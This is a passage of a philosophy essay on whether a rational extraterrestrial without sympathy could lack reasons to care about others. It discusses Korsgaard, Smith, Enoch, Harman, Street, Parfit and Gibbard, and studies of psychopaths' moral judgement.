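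So Korsgaard seems to show that agents can understand one another's reasons, but her argument needs them to share those reasons, and Black understands White's reasons without sharing them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* reports a broader criticism. Kantians like Korsgaard say all agents who reason properly will arrive at the same reasons for action, whatever they initially valued. Critics say she can guarantee this only by tacitly assuming the independent moral facts she claims to do without.

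*An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* defends a qualified version of the disputed step differently, using Adam Smith's theory of moral feelings and his idea of an impartial spectator. This may better describe how people come to value one another, but a defence that depends on our feelings is unlikely to bind a creature that lacks them.

Korsgaard expects alien scientists to share our most general ideas of what is good and right, since anyone who asks what to believe is already asking what they ought to do. She allows that their answers might differ from ours because they might face different problems. But she assumes that these scientists are social beings, and an extraterrestrial might not be.

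### Smith's ideal agent

In *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Michael Smith tries to reach the same result from the nature of agency rather than from what happens when people talk to each other. He starts from the fact that most standards apply only to some agents. Club rules bind members, and laws bind people within a state's borders. Even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights covers only what humans do to humans, so it leaves out dolphins and extraterrestrials. Smith thinks that there is only one standard of reason, however, and that it applies to every possible rational agent.

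He defines a rational agent as one that can form beliefs in the light of evidence, and so come to know what the world is like, and can also realise its desires. Each of these capacities brings a standard with it. If someone rigs a tank so that an empty corner seems to contain food, a hungry fish will swim there and get nothing. The fish has failed by a standard that comes from its own attempt to get food, because its picture of the tank led it to the wrong place.

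Agents with more complicated minds can fail in more ways. Smith imagines a case in which he wants health more than pleasure, but the smell of an unhealthy dish carries him away and he eats it. He has satisfied a desire, so he hasn't been wholly irrational, but he has failed to satisfy his desires in proportion to their strength.

Self-control can prevent this kind of mistake. Suppose Smith has promised his mother to eat well, and picturing her disappointed face is enough to make him push the plate away. An extraterrestrial that grew up without a mother couldn't use this trick. Smith suggests that its self-control might take a form that humans would struggle even to understand. But its self-control would still guard against the same failures.

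So far, this standard doesn't require the extraterrestrial to care about anyone. We want some things for their own sake, and reason seems neither to require nor to forbid these intrinsic desires. One person loves pistachio ice cream and another can't stand it, and neither is irrational. David Hume thought that all intrinsic desires were like this. Smith has long disagreed. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, however, Smith (2024) says that his argument in his earlier book, *The Moral Problem*, was wrong, and that an argument from the nature of agency is more promising.

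Smith is motivated partly by the way we blame people. We hold that anyone who can understand what it is to harm someone must not do it, and we excuse only those who can't see that it is wrong or can't control themselves. That makes sense only if reason is enough to show an agent why it shouldn't cause harm. But Smith accepts that this shows only what a moral prohibition would have to be like. There might be no such prohibitions, as J. L. Mackie believed.

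To argue that one standard binds every rational agent, Smith describes an ideal agent, one that nobody could criticise from the standpoint of reason. It would have the greatest possible capacity to know the world, whatever the world was like, and to realise its desires, whatever they were. Its success wouldn't depend on luck.

Suppose this agent has an intrinsic desire to believe that grass is red. Because grass is green, the agent can't both realise this desire and know the colour of grass, so one of its capacities gets in the way of the other. Smith argues that if reason put no limits on desires, there couldn't be an ideal agent.

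To solve this, he conjectures that an ideal agent must also have a stronger desire not to interfere with its own capacity to know. It may still want to believe that grass is red, but it wants this less, so it lets itself see that grass is green.

The same conflict can arise over time. A person's strongest desire today might be to act against her own desires tomorrow. An ideal agent would therefore also need a strong desire not to interfere with its present or future capacity to realise its desires, as long as its later desires wouldn't lead it to interfere with itself in turn. Smith distinguishes this from wanting to minimise interference overall. If an agent's later self can control itself, the agent must leave it to do so, even though it may sometimes fail. An ideal agent would also want to develop and maintain its capacities, so it must want to help itself as well as not to interfere.

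Smith then argues that you are at the mercy of other people in much the same way that your future self is at the mercy of your present self. If your present self just happens not to want anything destructive, your future self has been lucky, and an ideal agent's success shouldn't depend on luck. An ideal agent could have desires that involve others, such as a desire for friendship. Its neighbours might leave it alone, but they could easily have wanted to interfere, and it might have been unable to stop them.

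An ideal agent would be much safer if its neighbours were ideal agents too, and if ideal agents cared about everyone's capacities. Then, even when the neighbours felt like interfering, they could recognise what their ideal selves would want and control themselves. Smith concludes that every ideal agent must have a strong desire to help other agents and not to interfere with them. He puts this as a pair of moral principles, "Help, but Do Not Interfere".

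If Smith is right, the uncaring extraterrestrial isn't fully rational, because it ignores a reason not to harm us. The principles also protect the extraterrestrial, since they concern the capacities of any agent, and killing it painlessly would permanently end its capacities. The acts they forbid can vary by species. Smith notes, for example, that there may be nothing wrong with punching a creature whose body fists can't damage. Smith (2025) holds in *The Ethics of Agency* that when the two principles conflict, we have to weigh them against each other. Listing them therefore doesn't settle whether we may kill the extraterrestrial if doing so would help many other agents.

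### Two doubts about Smith's argument

Smith's ideal is very demanding, and it isn't clear why the best agent must be one that would succeed with any desires and in any world. A kitchen clock can be a good clock even though it would stop under water. Similarly, an agent whose desires never clash with its knowledge might have nothing wrong with it, even though it would have run into trouble if it had wanted to believe that grass was red. Smith would reply that such an agent is merely lucky. Perhaps it is, but we don't usually call people irrational for having been lucky in their desires.

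In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, Bukoski (2016) attacks this part of the argument. According to Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Bukoski argues that Smith can't defend several premises he needs about what ideal agents desire. Bukoski also denies that Smith can use his account of reasons to derive reasons for the rest of us from the desires of ideal agents. Lindeman thinks Smith can answer both objections.

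Even if we accept the ideal, the step from oneself to others looks weak. My present and future selves are the same agent, so if I wreck my memory today, I am the one who can't remember things tomorrow. You and I are different agents, so although your concern for me makes my capacities more secure, my concern for you does nothing for mine unless you care about me in return. Similarly, my neighbour's sprinklers make my house safer from fire whether or not I offer to pay for them.

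It isn't clear what is irrational about an agent that wants everyone else to be helpful but cares only about itself. Smith's answer depends on there being one ideal for all agents. He reasons that if an ideal agent needs helpful neighbours, who are agents too, then helpfulness is part of what makes them ideal, and so part of what makes any agent ideal. But their helpfulness might make them good neighbours without making them better agents. An uncaring extraterrestrial could know as much as a kind one and realise as many of its own desires.

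It might also protect itself in other ways, such as by being very hard to attack. Its defences could fail, but so could its neighbours' self-control. Smith claims only that ideal neighbours would keep an agent safe in a great many of the situations that could easily have arisen.

### Enoch's shmagents

Korsgaard and Smith are both constitutivists. They think some reasons bind every agent because those reasons follow from what it is to be an agent. David Enoch, the view's best-known critic, says in a later chapter, *Constitutivism*, that the view is attractive because it promises to explain reasons, and perhaps morality, without any mysterious facts.

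In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) asks why we should care what agency involves. Suppose you move pieces around a chessboard without following the rules, and someone objects that you aren't playing chess. You could agree and say you are playing another game, "shmess". The rules of chess don't give you a reason to play chess. Enoch's "shmagent" is in a similar position. It is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever the constitutivist says is essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells it that no agent can fail to value humanity, it can reply that it must then be a shmagent and is happy to stay one.

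Constitutivists usually reply that we can't leave agency the way we can leave a chess game. Anyone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is considering whether to do something and asking for a reason, and so is already an agent. A critic can answer that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to play it well. For example, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day might have no reason to win.

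Some defenders of constitutivism don't think it needs this reply. According to *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Enoch's objection looks stronger than it is because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Parenthood may work the same way. A couple may have had no good reason to have a child, but now that they are parents, they have every reason to feed it.

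That seems a good answer to the question of why anyone should be an agent. But it leaves open how much agency involves, and the case of the extraterrestrial depends on that. The extraterrestrial weighs evidence, compares plans and asks what it has reason to do. If that is enough for agency, it is bound by the norms of evidence and planning, but those norms don't cover how to treat others. If agency also requires respect for others, the extraterrestrial is a shmagent, and the usual reply to Enoch fails because a being can ask for reasons without being an agent.

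Calling the extraterrestrial a shmagent would also be a strange way to defend shared standing. It would guarantee that all rational agents respect others, but only by excluding the extraterrestrial, which reflects on its reasons as well as we do. Smith avoids this problem by holding that concern for others belongs to ideal agency, so the extraterrestrial is still an agent, but one that falls short of the ideal. He still has to explain why it should care about falling short if it is already getting what it wants.

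### Reasons that don't depend on agency

If all these derivations fail, the extraterrestrial may still have a reason to care about others. Substantive moral realists believe that facts about reasons don't depend on anyone's mind, so they don't need to derive them from agency. If the roof is about to fall in, you have a reason to leave the building even if you don't know about the danger. Korsgaard, who rejects this kind of realism, points out that a realist can extend the idea to people who are mistaken about reasons themselves. In an example she borrows from T. M. Scanlon, a driver knows he will hit a pedestrian unless he turns the wheel, but doesn't believe that this is a reason to turn. The realist can say that he has a reason to turn anyway.

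The extraterrestrial could be like the driver, and we might not be able to change its mind. Korsgaard reports that Scanlon told her he doesn't think argument can bring everyone to see every reason they have.

Step 3 would then be false, because no agent would lack a reason to care about others. But the realist gives up Kant's aim of showing that reason alone could lead any rational being to the moral law. Without such a proof, we need another ground for thinking that suffering gives every agent a reason and doesn't just move creatures like us. Most people find it obvious that it does, but they all belong to the one rational species we know, so their agreement is weak evidence about other rational agents.

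## The case that reasons depend on what an agent already values

David Hume thought that we can correct our beliefs by reasoning but can't work out what to want by reasoning alone. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to scratching one's finger. He argued that we use reason to discover what is true or false. Beliefs can be false because they represent the world as being a certain way, but desires, like thirst, represent nothing and so can't be false. We can therefore criticise a desire as unreasonable only by criticising the beliefs behind it. You may want a pear because you think it is ripe, and stop wanting it when you learn that it isn't. Or you may choose a means that won't get you what you want. In both cases, Hume says, only the mistaken belief is strictly unreasonable.

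If Hume is right, the uncaring extraterrestrial isn't going against reason. But step 3 of the argument from variation is that such an agent could have no reason to care about others, and Hume's argument doesn't quite show that. It limits what counts as contrary to reason but doesn't explain where reasons come from. Some readers take Hume to deny that anyone has reasons for action. On that reading, the extraterrestrial has no reason to care about us, but we also have no reason to care about it or about one another.

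In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her existing motivations. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't, because his deliberation rests on a false belief.

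Williams's condition is easier to meet than it sounds. He counts a person's loyalties, projects and emotional habits among her motivations, as well as her desires. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, finds this list so mixed that it may cover anything about a person that could explain her behaviour. Deliberation also includes imagination, so a man who thinks he doesn't care about his brother may find that he does when he pictures him dead.

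Williams's main argument is that reasons must be able to explain actions. If something is a reason for you, it must be possible for you to act on it, and a fact unconnected to anything you care about couldn't move you to act, however clearly you thought. Williams discusses a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't see why he should stop. On Williams's view, we can call him selfish or brutal, but he has no reason to be kinder if nothing he cares about could lead him to change.

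This condition alone doesn't establish step 3. A Kantian can accept it and still say that sound deliberation would lead any agent to respect others, whatever it valued at first. A realist can reject the condition by pointing to the driver who doesn't see why he should avoid hitting a pedestrian. He seems to have a reason to turn the wheel, and it isn't obvious that he would lose this reason if no amount of thinking could bring him to see it.

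### Harman's beings from space

Gilbert Harman applied a Humean view of reasons to a case much like ours. Harman (2015), the Spanish edition of his 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended", titled *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and have no concern for human life or happiness, so the fact that an action would hurt one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would resist and think badly of them, but as terrible enemies to repel or even destroy.

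Harman calls the judgements that don't fit these beings "inner judgements". An inner judgement says that someone ought or ought not to do something, or was right or wrong to do it. It implies that the person has reasons to act accordingly, and normally also that the speaker and the audience endorse those reasons. If you tell a friend he ought to visit his mother, you assume he has a reason to go and that it is a good one. Calling someone an enemy, or evil, doesn't imply that he has any reason to behave differently.

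"Ought" has other uses, and Harman separates them with the example of a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His job today is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Detectives waiting at the bank can say that the killer ought to arrive soon, meaning that they expect him, or that he ought to use the back door, meaning that this would be the sensible way to do it. They can also say that such murders ought not to happen. Harman rejects only the moral judgment that the killer himself ought not to kill Ortcutt, because moral considerations carry no weight with him. He would laugh at them, though he might listen if someone mentioned that he might get caught.

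Harman writes the moral "ought" as Ought(A, D, C, M), which means roughly that, given an agent A's motivating attitudes M and the considerations C, A has the best reasons to do D. Speakers usually leave M out because they assume that everyone present shares it, but someone who doesn't share it might say, "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek, but I'm going to hit back." Harman suggests that the shared attitudes are intentions to keep to a tacit agreement, provided that others do too. On this view, an act is wrong only relative to an agreement, much as a dog is large only relative to other dogs, and the beings from space have made no such agreement with us.

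Many people would readily say that the killer ought not to kill Ortcutt. Harman tries to bring out the oddity of saying this with a more extreme case. He thinks it sounds too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. One possible explanation is that any ordinary word sounds weak beside a crime of that size. Harman replies by comparing Hitler with Stalin. Someone who views Stalin favourably might believe that he dreaded killing millions of people but thought the alternative was worse. This person could naturally add that it was still wrong of him, even though his crime was also enormous. Harman concludes that the remark about Hitler sounds odd because moral considerations couldn't motivate Hitler. The comparison is weak evidence for anyone who finds nothing odd in that remark.

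A bigger problem is that Harman assumes, without argument, that the beings from space lack a reason to spare us. He assumes that Kant was wrong to think reason could motivate by itself, and says he is leaving the defence of that for another time. Someone who thinks that suffering gives every agent a reason can accept everything Harman says about inner judgements and still make such judgements about the beings from space.

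Harman, in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, recalls putting a similar case to his students. Martians arrive who can't be harmed, don't care about humans and "have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming" them. Some students say it wouldn't be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Others say it would be, but back down when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third kind of student says she thought he meant that the Martians had no selfish reason, and she can't see how they could lack a moral one. Harman takes this as strong evidence that she isn't a relativist. She has also noticed that his description has two parts. Harman can stipulate that the Martians don't care about humans, but not that they therefore have no reason to refrain, because that is what he and the student disagree about.

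### Street's Humean constructivism

Sharon Street calls her account of reasons Humean constructivism. According to Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, she holds that something is a reason for an agent if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. On this view, reasons are constructed from what an agent already values, and no values are built into reason itself.

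Valuing is more complicated than wanting. In an example of Street's that Walden quotes, a friend who lent her a car two months ago is now asking for a favour. She sees the loan as a reason to say yes, which is different from the way she might want a doughnut.

*Applications in Metaethics*, a handout by Selim Berker, explains what scrutiny involves. Suppose you think that you have a conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that flying is the only way to get there in time, and that you have no reason to get on a plane. Street thinks nobody could hold all three judgements at once in full awareness. So if you have a conclusive reason by your own standards to get to Rome immediately, those standards also give you a reason to fly, even if you haven't realised that flying is the only way.

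Sometimes a person's judgements conflict. In an example from *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), Beth thinks she has a conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and a conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street would ask which judgement is more deeply Beth's, which depends on how strongly she holds each one and how central it is to her other values. Presumably this is the judgement about her life, so she should not eat the chili. Agents can therefore be badly wrong about their own reasons, even though those reasons depend on what they value.

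Korsgaard also starts from the point of view of someone who values things, but thinks that valuing anything commits an agent to valuing humanity. Street thinks it commits an agent to very little besides coherence and taking the necessary means to its ends. She says that if human beings have similar reasons, that is because they happen to start with similar values and live in similar circumstances.

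Values can be contingent in this way and still be stable. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, defends a version of Humean constructivism that compares values with money and soccer tournaments, which exist only because people keep them going but can't be abolished by any one person. Someone who refuses to see other people as equals still violates his society's norms, and others can blame him for it. That seems a good answer to the worry about humans who reject their society's values. But the extraterrestrial doesn't belong to our society. Our norms being well established doesn't give it a reason to follow them, just as the euro's strength doesn't give it a reason to want euros.

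Berker raises a more basic objection. Suppose Anna thinks that Ben has a conclusive reason to get to Rome, and flying is the only way. By Anna's lights, Ben has a reason to fly, but it doesn't follow that he has one, because Anna may be wrong about him. Berker asks why Anna's judgements should settle the matter when they are about her own reasons. Street presents her view as an analysis of what valuing involves, but Berker argues that she also needs a substantive claim about reasons, that an agent's own values determine which ones it has. Many people find that claim plausible when the agent is choosing a holiday. But a realist would reject it for the extraterrestrial, while granting that by its own lights the extraterrestrial has no reason to care about us.

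### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Street's view allows for some very strange agents, which she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". One comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This man cares about his future pains and pleasures much as we do, except for any that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a conventional calendar. When Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain in the normal way.

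Most people think this man is irrational, but his preferences may be perfectly coherent. If so, Street has to say that on Monday he has good reason to choose the agony. Her paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) imagines such a person in detail to make this easier to accept. According to Richard Chappell's "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), she considers two versions of him.

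In the first version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges the agonising operation, and on Tuesday he desperately tries to cancel it. His earlier self may even have to plot against his Tuesday self to make sure the operation goes ahead. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. This may seem badly wrong to us, but perhaps only because the Monday man is mistreating the Tuesday man, as one person might mistreat another.

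In the second version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't care about Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Perhaps because of some peculiar evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't mind it, and he is just as calm about it beforehand and afterward. It is much less obvious that Indy makes a mistake when he books the operation for Tuesday, and his choice even sounds sensible.

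Chappell thinks Indy seems sensible only because he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. So his preference may follow a difference in how the pain feels, and not the day of the week. (Indy also differs from the man in Parfit's original example, who minds his pain on Tuesdays as much as anyone.)

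Chappell therefore proposes a third version, in which the man's experiences are the same every day and he ignores Tuesday's pain only because it falls on a Tuesday. To test for this attitude, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. The man can choose intense suffering next Tuesday, while the machine convinces him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain. Or he can choose moderate suffering on the actual Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he picks Tuesday, he no longer looks sensible, and Chappell finds him as irrational as ever.

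Street could accept the second result. This man is coherent, so on her view he has a reason to choose Tuesday, however bizarre that seems to us. Chappell's example doesn't prove her wrong, but it removes much of the support her view got from Indy's case, because the surer we are that the man really will suffer, the harder it is to believe that he has no reason to avoid it.

Parfit thought the man was irrational, however coherent his preferences were. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and that a theory is false if it implies that someone has no such reason because he lacks the desire, even after careful thought. On Parfit's view, the reason comes from what agony is like for the person who feels it. He could agree that Indy has little reason to avoid a sensation that he doesn't mind. But on his view, someone who will be in agony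 on Tuesday already has a reason on Monday to avoid it, whatever he cares about that day.

I think Parfit has the stronger argument, but it doesn't help much with the extraterrestrial. The Tuesday man ignores his own pain because it falls on a Tuesday, which is an arbitrary distinction. The extraterrestrial ignores the pain of others, and the distinction between oneself and others isn't arbitrary in the same way. Henry Sidgwick called it real and fundamental. So an agent could have a reason to avoid its own agony every day without having any reason to prevent ours. Parfit believed that we have reasons to care about other people's suffering, but he needed more than the Tuesday case to show it.

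### A perfectly coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who aims only to make others suffer as much as possible, is closer to the extraterrestrial. According to Guardo, Street thinks such a being is entirely possible and would have conclusive reasons to torture others for fun.

Street's method of imagining an eccentric in detail also shows how much Gibbard's Caligula differs from the Roman emperor. The emperor enjoyed admiration, feared for his life and is said to have loved his sister Drusilla. If his cruelty undermined things he valued more deeply, he had reasons to stop even on Street's view. Gibbard's coherent Caligula wants admiration only if it brings him more victims, and he loves nobody. He would gladly change places with a victim if that somehow increased the total suffering of everyone else. He understands what pain is like for those who feel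 it, uses that understanding to cause more of it, and never wishes he were different.

By this point, Caligula is more like an extremely intelligent predator that lives on suffering than like a cruel human being. Harman's word "enemy" fits him well. It would seem odd to tell him that he had made an error in his reasoning, and we would be more likely to lock him up.

But the charge of irrationality may seem less convincing for a reason that doesn't support Street's view. As we fill in the details, we become more certain that nothing we say will change Caligula's mind, so there seems to be less point in telling him that he is wrong. He could still be wrong, just as someone who will never listen to a correction can still have made a mistake in arithmetic. A realist can agree that Caligula is coherent and that arguing with him is useless, and still say that his victims' pain is a reason for him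 to stop.

The extraterrestrial doesn't count suffering as a reason, but unlike Caligula, it doesn't want anyone to suffer. People who can't believe that Caligula has reasons to torture may therefore find it easier to believe that the extraterrestrial has no reason to help. But the two cases work the same way on Street's account, so she can't accept one conclusion and reject the other.

### If humans lived like hive-bees

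Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a different way of life would have given us a different conscience. If humans grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The passage supports the claim that values are contingent. It seems obvious to us that we shouldn't kill our brothers, but it would seem just as obvious to the bee-like humans that they should. They might be as intelligent as we are and think through their values as carefully. If reasons come from what an agent values, their reasons could be very different from ours.

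Darwin's example has limits, though. It concerns what these creatures would think was their duty, and they might be mistaken. It also doesn't describe creatures without sympathy, since hive-bees defend their colony at the cost of their lives. A bee-like human might care deeply about her sisters. A realist could say that both species have the same basic reason to protect their communities, and that this reason requires different acts in a hive and in a village.

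Street's Darwinian dilemma is an argument against realists that moves from the history of our values to the nature of reasons. A realist who accepts that natural selection has greatly influenced what we value can say that this influence had nothing to do with the truth about value. Street replies that we would then be like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. If we had arrived at the truth, it would be pure luck, and we should suspect that most of our values are mistaken.

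The realist can instead say that selection pushed us towards the truth, because ancestors who could recognise real reasons left more descendants. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that people who valued their children's survival tended to look after their children, and so had more descendants, whether or not children's survival was independently valuable. Constructivism avoids both problems, since on that view there are no independent facts for our values to match.

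Street compares the realist to someone who insists she has won the New York Lottery when her only evidence is that she bought a ticket. Countless systems of values are coherent, including Caligula's, and evolution could have led us to many of them. If only one is correct, the realist needs a reason to think it is ours.

Chappell accepts that realists must think of themselves as lucky. But he points out that the lottery comparison works only if each coherent system of values is about equally likely to be correct. We know that each lottery ticket has the same chance because we know how the draw works, but no random draw determined which values are correct. Chappell thinks that, before we consider any evolutionary history, pain is far more likely to be bad than good, and he sees nothing in Street's argument to change his mind.

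Chappell admits that Caligula could say the same thing in reverse. A correct view and a mistaken one can have the same form. He compares Caligula to someone who, like the creature that doubts each new sunrise, expects the future to be unlike the past. Such a person may be perfectly coherent, and we may have no argument that they would accept, but we don't conclude that our own expectations are just as bad. Parfit made a similar point about a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumptions about what time it is. Nobody could meet that demand, but the clock might still be right.

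This seems to me a good defence against the claim that realists must give up their view, but it provides no positive evidence that suffering gives the extraterrestrial a reason. We can also check tomorrow morning whether the sun rises as we expect, whereas it is hard to think of a similar check on our values. Someone who already finds it obvious that everyone's pain matters can reasonably go on believing it, but the defence offers little help to someone in doubt.

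Guardo raises a different difficulty for Street. Street argues that constructivism follows from every possible practical point of view, because any agent who considers the Darwinian dilemma should accept its conclusion. But she also thinks that reasons for belief depend on what a believer already values. Guardo imagines a believer called Shannon who doesn't count simplicity or explanatory power in favour of a scientific hypothesis, and so would have no reason to prefer Street's evolutionary explanation. Guardo doesn't think this matters much in practice, because actual realists do value good explanations. Still, a sufficiently unusual extraterrestrial might have no reason to believe Street's theory, even if the theory correctly explained why the extraterrestrial had no reason to care about us.

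### Walden on practical reason "as such"

Street and Korsgaard disagree about how much follows from practical reason "as such", the general capacity to deliberate that all rational agents have. Walden objects that they consider only this capacity and an agent's particular values. He thinks an agent's reasons also depend on features of the agent that aren't values and aren't shared by all rational agents.

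The social norms an agent has absorbed are one such feature. When Igor gets to the museum and sees people standing in a row, he joins the end of it. Because he has absorbed the norm of queuing, he sees the row as a queue and never considers walking past it. Walden compares such norms to grammar. It is a contingent fact that you speak English, and English grammar shapes how you pursue whatever aims you have, such as asking for a cup of tea, without being an aim itself.

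Another is having a certain kind of body. For creatures like us, how to drink tea is a question about what to do with our arms and hands. When Igor wants a sip, he doesn't consider teleporting the tea into his mouth and then remember that he can't. A rational creature with a different body would start from a different question. Walden suggests that practical reason "as such" is only an abstraction from this bodily kind of thinking.

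Walden argues that Street's theory can't explain some obvious reasons without such features. Suppose Igor lives in a society that prizes honour, and someone insults him. He values his honour, so he seems to have a reason to challenge the man to a duel. But Street's principle gives him that reason only if a duel is a necessary means to keeping his honour, and strictly speaking it isn't. He could give a brilliant speech that persuaded everyone to despise duelling, or find a very clever way to humiliate the other man. Walden's solution is that Igor's upbringing has ruled these options out, so the duel is necessary given the options open to someone like him.

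It is strange to think that Igor can gain a reason to fight because he can't take the alternatives seriously. If a friend talked him into giving the speech, we would naturally say he had never needed to fight. Walden's point about bodies is harder to reject, although one could reply that a body, like a café's location, only affects which means are available. Walden answers that although we choose between cafés, we never deliberate as if we had no body and then add one as a further fact.

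If Walden is right, more can vary between rational agents than Street's theory suggests. On Street's view, the same standard, coherence with one's own values, applies to the extraterrestrial and to us, and only the values differ. On Walden's view, two agents with the same values may also get from values to reasons in different ways. That seems to be the variation in rationality that step 3 needs, but Walden's examples of norms come from human life, where people who grew up with duels have the same moral standing as people who grew up with lawsuits. A defender of the argument from variation would still have to explain why a similar difference should affect an extraterrestrial's moral standing.

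### What follows if Street is right

If Street is right, an agent without sympathy may have no reason to respect us, and may make no mistake in ignoring our interests. Whether it has a reason depends on what else it values. An extraterrestrial that cared about no one might still value keeping its promises, or want the universe to contain many kinds of mind, and it might realise on reflection that killing us would conflict with one of these values. It could also have selfish reasons to leave us alone while we were useful or dangerous. It would have no reason to spare us only if nothing it valued counted in favour of doing so, even once it knew all the facts.

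That would make the second half of step 3 true. But the extraterrestrial would be rational by the same standard as we are, so we would still need a separate argument for denying it the moral standing we have.

Street's view also leaves open whether we have a reason to respect the extraterrestrial. On that view, our reasons depend on our values, not its own, and many people value the lives of creatures that will never care about them. Whether moral standing would then depend on who is doing the valuing is a further question. Harman said we could repel or even destroy his beings from space, but he imagined them attacking us, whereas the extraterrestrial in the opening example threatened no one.

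## Whether an agent without sympathy or empathy can be fully rational

A man walks past a cyclist who has fallen and broken her arm. He may think she is only resting, in which case he has missed a fact. He may think he ought to stop but be too lazy, which most philosophers count as a failure of reason. Or he may know how much her arm hurts but not see why her pain should matter to him. The uncaring extraterrestrial would walk past for this last reason. Kant would say it is making a mistake, while Street would say it need not be.

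Some people seem indifferent to others, and philosophers have hoped to learn from them whether indifference is a fault in reasoning. Philosophers have mostly discussed psychopaths, who often seem clever but treat people badly, and autistic people, who may find it hard to tell what others feel but can be very conscientious.

### Nichols's argument from psychopaths

Psychologists usually identify psychopaths with a revised version of Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. An assessor gives a person 0, 1 or 2 points for each of twenty traits, such as callousness, superficial charm and impulsivity. According to Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, a score of 30 is enough for a diagnosis, and the average person scores about 4. Less than one per cent of people are psychopaths, and most of those are men. Psychopaths aren't especially sadistic, so they are more like the extraterrestrial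 than like Gibbard's Caligula.

Psychopaths typically do at least as well as other people on intelligence tests, and many are good at manipulating others. Shaun Nichols argues that psychopaths are a problem for moral rationalism, the view that we make moral judgements by using reason. If that view were right, people who reason well should be good at telling right from wrong.

Nichols relies on a test that Elliot Turiel developed for children. Turiel distinguished moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventional ones, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school. By about age four, most children treat the two kinds of rule differently. They think hitting is more serious and would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas wearing pyjamas would be fine with her permission. Many people with severe cognitive disabilities also do well on this test, but psychopaths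 seem to do badly.

Nichols thinks psychopaths fail the test because other people's suffering doesn't upset them. He concludes that poor reasoning isn't the cause, since people who reason much less well pass. On his view, our most basic moral judgements depend on both rules against harming people and an emotional reaction to harm, and psychopaths know the rules but lack the reaction.

Even if Nichols is right, that doesn't settle whether reason requires concern for others. He offers an account of how human beings come to make moral judgements, and a Kantian could say that the moral law binds psychopaths whether or not they recognise it. But Kant also thought that reason was enough to lead any rational being to the moral law, and intelligent people who couldn't find it would count against that claim.

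### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

The evidence that psychopaths fail Turiel's test comes mainly from James Blair's study *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995). Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders, all in British secure hospitals. He told them stories about children who broke rules, for example by hitting another child or talking in class. He asked whether each act was wrong, how serious it was and why, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

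The psychopaths distinguished much less clearly between the two kinds of rule. They said that talking in class, like hitting, would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to get out of hospital and were trying to show how well they had learned the rules. They were also less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

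If Blair's suggestion is right, we can't infer from the test what the psychopaths understood. A student who wants to impress a strict examiner might call every spelling mistake a disaster, even though he knows some matter more than others. Twenty people is also a very small sample for a finding that philosophers have cited so often.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the test to deal with this problem in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* They gave a list of acts to 109 prisoners with a wide range of psychopathy scores. They told the prisoners how many of the acts other people considered wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts, so calling everything wrong no longer made a prisoner look good. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest, though some components of psychopathy were associated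 with poorer results, as was lower intelligence. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

This test also has a weakness, because a prisoner can do well on it by knowing what other people think, much as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids. Michael Smith and others have said that psychopaths use moral words only in this "inverted commas" sense, so when they call an act "wrong" they mean that people call it wrong. The 2012 results don't rule that out.

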